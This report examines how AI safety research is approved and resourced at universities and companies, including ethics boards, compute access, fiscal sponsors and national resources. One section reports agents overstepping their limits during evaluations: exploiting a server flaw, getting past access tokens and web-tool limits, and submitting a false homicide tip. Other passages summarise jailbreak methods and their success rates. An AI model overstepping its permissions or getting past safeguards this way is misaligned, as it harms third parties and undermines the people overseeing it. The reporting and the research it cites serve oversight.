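Suppose five researchers, two of them foreign nationals, fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model and want to know whether it gives harmful advice. They plan to pay sixty adults to spend an hour asking it about health, money or relationships, and to publish the transcripts. They need four H100 GPUs for two weeks and an online platform to recruit participants, and they already have the funding.

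### One study in two settings

The documented durations in the table come from published accounts, including universities' own estimates for ethics review. The illustrative durations are assumptions, because figures for most of these steps are hard to find.

| Step | At a university | At a company |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | The ethics board: two to six weeks if expedited, one to three months for the full board (documented) | Usually optional. A commercial board, if the company hires one: one to two weeks (illustrative) |
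| Computing time | The purchasing office: one day under an existing cloud contract, four weeks for a new one (illustrative) | The team's manager: one day (illustrative) |
| Security check on the recruitment platform | The information-security office: six weeks, or none if it has already approved the platform (illustrative) | Security and privacy staff: two weeks (illustrative) |
| Permission to use the open-weight model | Legal counsel and the IT office, which also check for bans: one week (illustrative) | Company lawyers: one week (illustrative) |
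| Export check for the foreign researchers | The export-control office: one week (illustrative) | Company lawyers, mostly at hiring: no added time (illustrative) |
| Publication of the paper and transcripts | The authors, within the terms the ethics board approved: no added time (illustrative) | Managers, lawyers and press staff: four weeks (illustrative), or six months for some papers at Google DeepMind (documented) |

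If the university has already approved the cloud service and the platform, the first participant could start after two weeks. If the ethics board waits for a six-week security check before starting its own six-week review, the delay is 12 weeks. The company could also start after two weeks but would spend another four on review before publishing. On these assumptions, a well-prepared university can publish sooner than the company, whose delays total six weeks, but a badly prepared one is delayed twice as long. Both groups also have to design the study, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that uplift experiments can take months to plan and run.

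When a review happens matters as well as how long it takes. An ethics board decides before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject a study because the findings make somebody look bad. A company's publication reviewers can, because they already know what the study found.

Having two foreign researchers should cause little delay at the university, because anyone can download the model and the group is free to publish its results. At the company, their involvement needs closer attention if the study also uses unpublished training code or an unreleased model. Government action can also affect them. For example, the June 2026 order against Claude briefly required a licence for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

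### What companies are spared

The Common Rule usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own research. In the best-known example, Facebook spent a week in January 2012 changing how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this would change what they posted. The users had agreed only to Facebook's general terms. Cornell University, where two of the three authors had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal that published the paper in 2014 later printed an expression of concern about consent, but noted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

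There are exceptions, including federally funded research, any study in Maryland, and trials of drugs and medical devices, which come under separate federal rules.

Companies also avoid the public purchasing rules. A manager who wants a particular supplier doesn't have to collect competing quotes to satisfy a federal grant, although most large firms have purchasing departments. In the example, two weeks on four GPUs at $2.50 an hour costs $3,360. A university that charges 55% overhead would take about $5,200 from the grant for the same work. A company has overheads too, but it seldom charges them to a research team as a percentage of each cloud bill. The research still takes up GPUs that the company could use to train a product or serve customers.

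Working inside a company may help most with access to data. A company can compare the sixty transcripts with its own users' conversations without signing a data use agreement, as long as privacy law and its promises to users allow it. OpenAI used its users' conversations this way in its study with MIT.

At least one step, licensing a model, can be harder for a company than for a university. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required firms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse, while a university can accept the standard licence.

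### Which companies use ethics boards

Some companies have set up their own boards, and others hire one for a particular study.

- **Microsoft** has an ethics board for its research division, registered with the federal government, that reviews studies with people.
- **Google DeepMind** has used an internal committee, with academics from outside the company, to review behavioural experiments. One tested whether an AI could help groups of British people find common ground on political questions.
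- **OpenAI** used WCG, a commercial board, for its trial with MIT.
- **Meta** created an internal review process after the Facebook experiment. Two employees, Jackman and Kanerva, described it in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Managers can approve routine studies, and a group that includes legal, policy and research staff considers sensitive ones.

Companies have practical reasons to pay for ethics review even when the law doesn't require it. Journals and conferences ask about it, university co-authors may need it, and participants are more likely to trust a study that has it. These reasons are weaker when a company doesn't plan to publish. Outsiders can't see whether internal studies were reviewed, so public examples probably overstate how often companies review their experiments. Some published studies also lack an ethics statement, including Scale AI and SecureBio's uplift study.

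An internal board can know a company's products well and answer quickly, but its members work for the organisation that wants the result. University boards have a milder version of this conflict, since a university also benefits from its professors' grants. The Common Rule requires a board to include at least one member with no other tie to the institution, but a company that sets up a board voluntarily does not have to include one.

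### How large the resource gap is

The newest figures are for AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Fortune (2026) reported just over $600 a day in mid-August. This growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. For the heaviest users, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives $23,000 a day.

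The typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs. Renting four H100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour each costs $240 a day. The median OpenAI researcher now uses AI worth ten times that much each day, not counting the chips that run the experiments. The $100,000 of cloud time in the earlier overhead example would pay for one researcher's AI use at that rate for about 42 working days.

List prices overstate what this costs OpenAI, which runs its own models and doesn't pay itself a profit margin. Heavy use also doesn't always produce useful work. The agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March, and only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Still, an academic who wanted the same help would have to pay close to the list price.

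Pay differs even more than computing budgets do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, roughly estimates that pay ranges from $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a few star researchers at companies. Ordinary company salaries are also high enough to attract the engineers a university would need to run a large cluster.

Universities already trailed companies in building large models in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year. Working on their own, companies built 16 of them and universities built one. Faster approvals would have changed those numbers very little, because the universities could not have paid for the training.

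### What holds company researchers back

Researchers at a company need permission to publish, and commercial interests can affect whether they get it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before releasing one. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had blocked work showing Google's Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rival models. It had also reportedly stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to attack a competitor. A person close to the company disputed this and said it did not block papers on security flaws, but routinely published them after giving the developer time to fix the problem.

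The harmful-advice study could face either objection, depending on who made the open-weight model. Publishing the worst answers from a rival's model might look hostile, while transcripts from the company's own model could become evidence in a lawsuit.

Lawyers can also shape a study before it starts. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. Those approvals show that research continued, but they don't identify any questions the lawyers removed.

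Besiroglu and colleagues list several commercial reasons for companies to publish some of their research, including recruiting scientists, attracting investors and stopping competitors from patenting an idea. These reasons encourage papers that make a company look capable. They give it less reason to publish results that might frighten customers, although a company that wants a reputation for safety may publish some of those too.

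Safety researchers at a large AI company can't use all of its computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team probably still had far more GPUs than most professors, but it had to compete for them with products that earned money.

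**Government requests.** In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks.

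Universities can face such requests too. In 1981, a study group that included university representatives recommended that academics voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. But the government can reach most advanced company research by calling a few executives. To restrain academics, it has to persuade researchers at many institutions, each of whom may refuse. This makes dangerous findings harder to contain, but it also makes it harder for the government to suppress research it has wrongly judged to be dangerous.

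### What lighter review cost in 2026

If companies could skip outside review without harming anyone, universities would have a strong case for dropping much of theirs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is evidence against that view. It describes cases in which Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
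- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- got around a fee or access token that protected data;
- used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the practical impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

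The best-documented case happened on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

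Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a real case or raised a family's hopes, and for more than two months nobody outside the company would have known it was false.

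Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension presumably also stopped tests that would only have read public pages. If Anthropic had checked each test beforehand, those might have continued, so light review may have delayed its researchers too.

A university might not have prevented the false tip. Its ethics board and information-security office could have missed the risk for the same reasons as in the UK AI Security Institute's test. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

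A much simpler check than an ethics application would have been enough in Philadelphia. Anthropic could have used saved copies of the webpages or blocked the agent from submitting forms on websites the company didn't own, and either would have taken far less time. The case strengthens the argument for a short technical review of agents that can act on the open internet, but it does little to justify a long wait for the harmful-advice study, in which the model talks only to people who have agreed to take part.

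Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing the incidents, since outsiders would probably never have learned of most of them otherwise. But the company chose when to publish and how much detail to give.

### Where universities have the advantage

University researchers can study problems that matter to few paying customers. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to GPT-4. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer. The same requests in English got harmful answers less than 1% of the time. Speakers of Zulu and Scots Gaelic are a small market for an AI company, but anyone with translation software could exploit the weakness.

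This freedom has limits. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics increasingly study models that companies have released. At NeurIPS, papers on Google's BERT language model and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. What companies release therefore affects which questions academics can ask. Some groups also rely on company money or free credits, which may make them reluctant to offend the donor.

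Academics can publish a damaging result without the permission of the company it damages. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used open-weight models to develop strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. The method also worked on commercial models. In one set of tests, it succeeded on about two-thirds of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers warned the companies before publishing.

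That study also applied one method to several companies' models, so readers could compare them. Companies sometimes do this too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings. They had better access than most academics get, and some of the results were unflattering. But the exercise required two competitors to agree, and each was evaluating a company whose customers it wanted.

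A university has no product in the comparison, so its ranking is easier to trust, but it may not be able to test every model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms restrict the jailbreaking that such a study needs, some universities ban Chinese models, and others tell researchers with defence funding to stop using Claude. A company would also face the providers' terms, but not a university's ban. An academic group could therefore be free to publish an unflattering comparison but have to leave out one of the models that readers most want to see.

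## Fiscal sponsors, shared clusters and commercial ethics boards

A university group facing a long wait for one approval can sometimes move that part of its project outside the university. A charity can hold the grant and sign the contracts, or a public computing centre can lend the group GPUs so it doesn't have to buy them. A group that studies people may be able to use a commercial ethics board. Some of the university's rules still apply to its staff, regardless of who holds the money.

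### How a fiscal sponsor works

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and spends grants, employs staff and signs contracts for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Ashgro, an American charity that sponsors AI safety projects, says in its *FAQs* that many private foundations fund only registered charities, and that setting one up is often too slow and expensive for a short project.

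Suppose a postdoctoral researcher leaves a university job and wins $200,000 from a foundation to red-team open-weight models for a year.

1. The sponsor checks that the work fits its charitable purpose and that the money is likely to arrive, and then signs an agreement with the researcher.
2. The foundation pays the sponsor, which takes its fee and sets the rest aside for the project.
3. The sponsor employs the researcher and any assistants, and runs the payroll.
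4. When the project needs GPUs, the sponsor accepts the cloud company's terms and pays the bill.
5. The sponsor keeps the accounts and files the tax returns while the researcher does the work.

Step 4 probably saves the most time. A private charity spending a foundation's money doesn't have to collect competing quotes under the federal grant rules, though the federal purchasing rules would apply if the money came from a federal grant. The charity can also accept an indemnity clause that a public university has no power to sign, but it then carries the risk itself.

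In this arrangement, called comprehensive or Model A sponsorship, the project legally becomes part of the charity. The sponsor has ultimate control of the project's assets and responsibility for its debts, as *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explains. In Model C, another common arrangement, the project is a separate legal entity and the sponsor only passes grants on to it. The project handles its own contracts, staff and debts, while the sponsor checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Model C solves a tax problem for a group that already has a company or association, but it does little for a laboratory that wants somebody else to handle its contracts.

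Some sponsors supervise their projects closely and restrict what they may spend money on, while others give them more freedom, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). A red-teaming group should ask whether the sponsor can delay a paper. Under Model A the sponsor is the researchers' employer, so it may have as much power over publication as a company does, unless the agreement limits that power.

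### Sponsors that work with AI safety researchers

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly helps groups that stay inside their universities. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), Andrew Critch founded it as a non-profit independent of any university so that it could act faster than a university and help several at once. A professor can let the university handle salaries and students, and ask BERI to hire an engineer or pay a cloud bill. In a call for new applicants, BERI (2022) reported providing more than $4 million in support since 2017 to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

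Funders sometimes split their support between a university and an outside organization to make use of this. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave BERI $59,400 for a Berkeley laboratory that studies how AI agents can work with people. It made a separate gift to the university for the same work (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative InterACT Lab*). In 2025 it split $380,800 between BERI and the University of Chicago for a student research fellowship (Longterm Wiki, *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*). When it paid $70,000 to expand BERI's 2024 intake, Open Philanthropy described the services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

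In January 2022, BERI also tried to measure its own effect by surveying 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 anonymous replies. Respondents thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more work for them. This is one of the few attempts to count the safety projects that university procedures might have stopped. But BERI ran the survey itself, chose mostly people it had helped recently, and heard from fewer than half of them. The results also don't separate the benefit of avoiding the university from the benefit of having extra staff and money.

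Other sponsors take on whole projects. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, employs people through legal entities in the United States and Britain and through a hiring agent elsewhere. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, which spent $19.7 million between them, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. Two of those projects, Epoch AI and the safety lab Apollo Research, have since left. Epoch's director says the team freed up hundreds of hours of work, though sponsors tend to publish comments from their most satisfied clients.

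Convergence Analysis, a smaller research charity, promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. It wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year and has worked with a team in Oxford, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Ashgro accepts smaller groups, including single researchers with a grant, and projects in most countries.

Manifund, a charity that lets chosen individuals ("regrantors") decide who gets grants, handles sponsorship and payments for them. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), it invites employees of AI companies to put their own money into the budgets they give away. That could produce quick, well-informed grants, but a group testing a company's model would need to disclose any funding from that company's staff.

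Effective Ventures, the best-known fiscal sponsor in this area, has stopped sponsoring projects. This pair of British and American charities hosted the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other organisations. After one of its large donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022, it agreed to pay about $27 million to the exchange's bankruptcy estate and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. Newer services partly replace it. Impact Ops, for example, supports projects that already have a legal entity or have decided to create one, according to a comment under *Announcing SparkWell*.

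### Sponsors' fees and university overhead

Private funders rarely pay a negotiated overhead rate as high as 55%, so comparing a sponsor's fee with that rate overstates the saving. The Gates Foundation, for example, pays American universities no more than 10% for indirect costs, and several funders of AI safety research set similar limits. The table compares the charges on two kinds of spending, on the assumption that Rethink Priorities applies its percentage to what a project spends and that the funder's cap applies to all direct costs.

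| Who holds the grant | Charge on $300,000 of salaries and cloud time | Charge on a $250,000 GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| A university, at a negotiated 55% | $165,000 | Nothing |
| A university, under a funder's 10% cap | Up to $30,000 | Up to $25,000 |
| Convergence Analysis, at about 7% of spending | $21,000 | $17,500 |
| Ashgro, at 5% to 10% of money received | $15,800 to $33,300 | $13,200 to $27,800 |
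| Rethink Priorities, from 14% | From $42,000 | From $35,000 |

On a capped grant, a sponsor saves little and may cost more than the university. A safety group with foundation money would mostly be paying a sponsor for speed. A sponsor saves a lot only when the funder would otherwise have paid the university's full rate. Even then, the university can be the cheapest option for a project that consists mainly of hardware.

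The two charges also pay for different things. University overhead helps to cover offices, electricity, libraries and the ethics board. A sponsored project has to pay for office space and a machine room out of the grant, so its running costs exceed the sponsor's fee. Universities lose money on many grants that cap overhead. Some refuse these grants or make the department cover the difference, which gives the funder another reason to send part of the money through a charity.

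### What the university still decides

A professor who runs a project through a charity but keeps a university job must still follow most of the university's rules. If university staff recruit participants or analyse their identifiable answers, the university normally requires its own ethics board to approve the study or accept another board's decision, even if the charity pays the participants.

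Many American universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work and expect them to disclose it. A professor who directs the sponsored project and also supervises students working on it may need a written plan to manage the conflict of interest, because the students' grades and the professor's outside pay could depend on the same results. Foreign doctoral students on US student visas generally can't take a paid job with an outside charity unless they get separate authorisation.

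When a researcher works at two institutions, both may claim the same invention. In *Stanford v. Roche*, a Stanford researcher had promised to assign future inventions to the university, but while working at a company he signed a form that immediately assigned them to the company. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal funding had not automatically made Stanford the owner, and the company's successor kept its share of the rights. Safety researchers are more likely to produce code than patents, but a researcher with two employers should still get both to agree on who owns the code before promising to release it.

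Export law applies to charities as well as universities. Published research can qualify for the fundamental research exclusion wherever people do it, but BIS's presumption that research is fundamental covers accredited universities, and a small charity seldom has an export-control office to show that its work qualifies. A model provider's usage policy also binds a charity that opens an account. A university rule that applies to a person may still apply when that person works through a charity. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln tells researchers with defence funding to stop using any Anthropic platform, and using a charity's account would not obviously exempt them.

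### Risks to staff, money and participants

People employed by a sponsor usually have a job only as long as the grant lasts. If the sponsor closes, they can lose their salary, benefits and possibly their visa at once. Rethink Priorities reports 32 successful visa sponsorships in Britain and the United States, so a sponsor can handle immigration well. But American universities can hire foreign staff on H-1B visas outside the yearly cap, whereas a charity can do so only if it qualifies, for example as a non-profit research organisation.

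Under Model A, the project's money legally belongs to the sponsor. When the International Humanities Center, a California charity that sponsored more than 200 projects, shut down in 2012, the projects lost close to $1 million it was holding for them. Before signing, a group can ask for the sponsor's audited accounts and for a clause that lets it move its remaining funds to another charity. The sponsor's creditors might still have a claim on the money, even if another project caused the debt.

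Sponsorship is weaker at protecting people outside the project. A sponsor checks that spending is lawful and charitable, but this does little to establish whether a persuasion experiment might distress someone. If a study is privately funded and involves no university staff, American law may not require any ethics review. Outsiders also can't easily find out what happened in a study. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* cites the charity's tax filing for its 2024 revenue of $4.2 million, but that total doesn't show how any one project treated its participants.

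Using a charity to pay a cloud bill faster seems hard to object to, because the university's review of a small rental protects so little. It is more objectionable to use one to run an experiment on people without ethics review. Funders are well placed to prevent this by withholding money for such a study until an ethics board has approved it.

### The American national resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free computing time on government and company machines. NSF launched it in January 2024 as a pilot due to expire after two years (GovExec, 2026), but the government is making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. Those totals don't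 show how many projects were about safety, although AI interpretability, security and trust are among the programme's priorities.

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with colleagues in Texas. The award pays for coordination and support, not for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In 2023 a federal task force had asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years to build the whole resource, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Coordination and support now have steady funding, but the computing hardware depends on other budgets and on companies' goodwill. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026)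 reported that the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause" in January 2026.

Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. They get a decision within three months and then spend one to three weeks getting set up. For tests of up to three months, they can instead make a start-up request, with a decision promised within two weeks. In the earlier example of a two-week check of a new trillion-parameter model, a start-up request could give researchers working access in perhaps three to five weeks, if the allocation were large enough. That may still be faster than arranging a new cloud contract, but using an existing contract is much faster.

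All users must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Foreign nationals can use most of the machines, though a few federal facilities ask for users' citizenship. Dahan and colleagues add that applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, which is useful to a group planning to test one of those partners' models.

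Projects must make their results public. That suits most academics and fits the export-control exclusion, but is awkward for a group that finds a dangerous jailbreak and wants to withhold the prompt. Teams should release everything they produce "to the extent possible", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. That wording probably leaves room to withhold a dangerous detail. Proposals must describe how the team will publish, so a red-teaming group would still do well to explain its plan there.

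Many of the same machines belong to ACCESS, NSF's older and broader programme for sharing research computers. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use* makes users responsible for working out, with their home institution, whether export or health-privacy law applies to them. Under ACCESS's published rules, self-employed and other unaffiliated people can't use its machines, even as members of somebody else's project. The award that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027.

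National machines have mostly served universities that were already strong in research. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, which says it is open to institutions of any size. But its reviewers look for evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, which teams at small colleges often lack. The start-up route should help such teams collect the measurements that a full proposal needs.

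### A charity's cluster and a shared microscope

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs that safety researchers can use for free, with support from its staff. The cluster supported the 2023 Carnegie Mellon study that used strings of characters to make several companies' models answer harmful requests. It also supported a project that, for a few hundred dollars, got Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

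Most academics can no longer apply to use the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster, which was built for AI safety research. In early 2025 the centre's form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, carried a notice that applications were closed. By that September the centre was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, according to its *Compute Cluster*. A group that wins such a grant gets money and GPUs through one application, but Schmidt Sciences' choice of grantees now determines which new outside groups can use the cluster.

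The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) serves interpretability researchers, who need to see inside a model as it works. Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on a national machine in Illinois. An ordinary cluster gives each user whole GPUs, and the user must then load a model that may fill several of them. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets many people share them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how a researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with the NNsight software and sends it to the shared model to run. The experiment might read the signals in one layer, change them and record how the answer differs. Some of these jobs take a fraction of a second.

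The service is currently free and open to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. They log in with their university accounts. For suitable studies, NDIF removes more administrative work than any other option here, because the group doesn't have to buy hardware or apply for computing time. It is much less useful for a group that needs to train a model or study one that NDIF doesn't host.

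### The British public machines

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to *AI Research Resource*. The national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), decides who may use them.

Its Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which users must spend within three months, enough to run four GPUs continuously. A staff member reviews each request, and applicants should have access within two months, according to UKRI guidance (2025). Charities can apply as well as universities, so a sponsored project in Britain could be eligible.

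Larger projects compete in occasional calls. The latest closed in July 2026 and offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. Academic projects needed a leader employed at lecturer level or above, which excluded most doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. According to UKRI's *AI open access call*, applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI chose among the strong ones partly at random. The priorities included medicine, fusion and AI for scientific discovery but not safety, so a safety group would have had to present its work as something like developing new algorithms.

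Some safety experiments are too large for one of these two routes and too small for the other. The six training runs in the earlier example, which test whether a 6.9-billion-parameter model can learn dangerous material that was not in its training data, would take about 37,000 GPU-hours on H100s. That is nearly four times the Gateway limit but below the 50,000-hour minimum for the large call. The group could add runs to reach the minimum, which might improve the study but would use public computing time mainly to satisfy a rule.

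UKRI can also pause anyone's access when the government urgently needs the machines. It promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but a pause could still make a group miss a conference deadline.

| Shared resource | Approvals it removes | Approvals it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Competing quotes, overhead on cloud time and usually a new cloud contract | Peer review, two progress updates, a final report and open publication |
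| The CAIS cluster | The same | A safety grant from Schmidt Sciences |
| NDIF | The same, and the search for a machine large enough to hold the model | An account tied to an American institution or collaborator |
| The British Gateway route | Purchasing | A short review by UKRI staff, including a compliance check |
| The British open call | Purchasing | Review by other applicants, including of the project's ethics, and questions about research security |

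None of these resources removes the need for ethics review, a data use agreement or an export check. A group that wants to analyse private conversations on a national machine must also check whether its data use agreement allows it to copy them there. In the United States, the 2023 task force supported an ethics advisory board for NAIRR. Stanford HAI had proposed such a board, and HAI's Russell Wald argued that the board could offer researchers computing power in return for adopting better practices. The NAIRR pilot's published review criteria cover feasibility, need and experience, but not ethics.

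### Credits instead of cash

Funders and companies can also give researchers computing time directly. The university charges no overhead on it because no money passes through the grant. At a 55% overhead rate, $100,000 of donated cloud credits replaces $155,000 of grant money. NAIRR distributes such credits from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and some model providers have their own access programmes.

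Even with credits, someone with signing authority has to accept the supplier's terms. Credits may also cover only part of the bill. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives academics free use of its AI chips, but users pay for storage and other cloud services, so a student without a budget can have a large allocation and be unable to start. Credits tie a group to one supplier for as long as they last.

For continuous use, public computers cost the funder less than subsidised commercial cloud credits. Stanford HAI calculated that the government would spend about a seventh as much on its own machines, though that estimate predates the current generation of chips.

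### Hiring an ethics board

Commercial ethics boards review studies for a fee. A company, a charity or an independent researcher can hire one directly, as Active Site did for its trial with novice biologists. A university researcher normally can't, because the university must first sign a reliance agreement accepting the outside board's decisions. Many American universities already have such agreements. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions to use a single board, which may be commercial. But universities often limit these agreements to medical trials, so a safety group should check that its study is covered before paying the fee.

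Large commercial boards can finish a review in a week or two, mainly because they meet far more often than a typical university board. They usually charge a few thousand dollars for a first full review and extra for each amendment. This is a small expense for a drug company, but the harmful-advice study in the earlier example pays sixty people $20 each for an hour, or $1,200 in total, so the ethics review could cost more than the participants. A university's own board usually charges its researchers nothing.

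A commercial ethics board depends for income on the people whose studies it reviews, so a board that rejects many studies may lose customers to a more lenient one. American rules don't generally require researchers to tell a new board that another has turned them down. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this by sending three boards a proposed trial of an invented surgical gel from an invented company. Two rejected the trial as unsafe. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it, and closed later that year after the deception became public.

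That case shows that a bad board could survive in the market, but two of the three boards did their job. Commercial boards answer that they charge the same fee whatever they decide, and that a scandal would ruin them. They also don't review colleagues whose grants help fund their own institution. Better evidence is scarce. GAO reported in 2023 that commercial boards' share of reviews of new-drug research had risen from 25% to 48% in nine years. It also reported that federal agencies inspected few boards of any kind and had no established way to measure how well boards protect people.

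For AI safety work, an ethics board's expertise may matter as much as its independence. A board that mostly reviews drug trials knows a lot about consent and injury but may never have considered what a participant could type into an unfiltered model or what the model could answer. A charity that hires such a board can attach sample transcripts from a trial run and ask the board to consult someone with red-teaming experience. To address suspicion that it paid for an easy approval, the charity can publish the board's decision letter with the paper and state whether any other board had refused the study.
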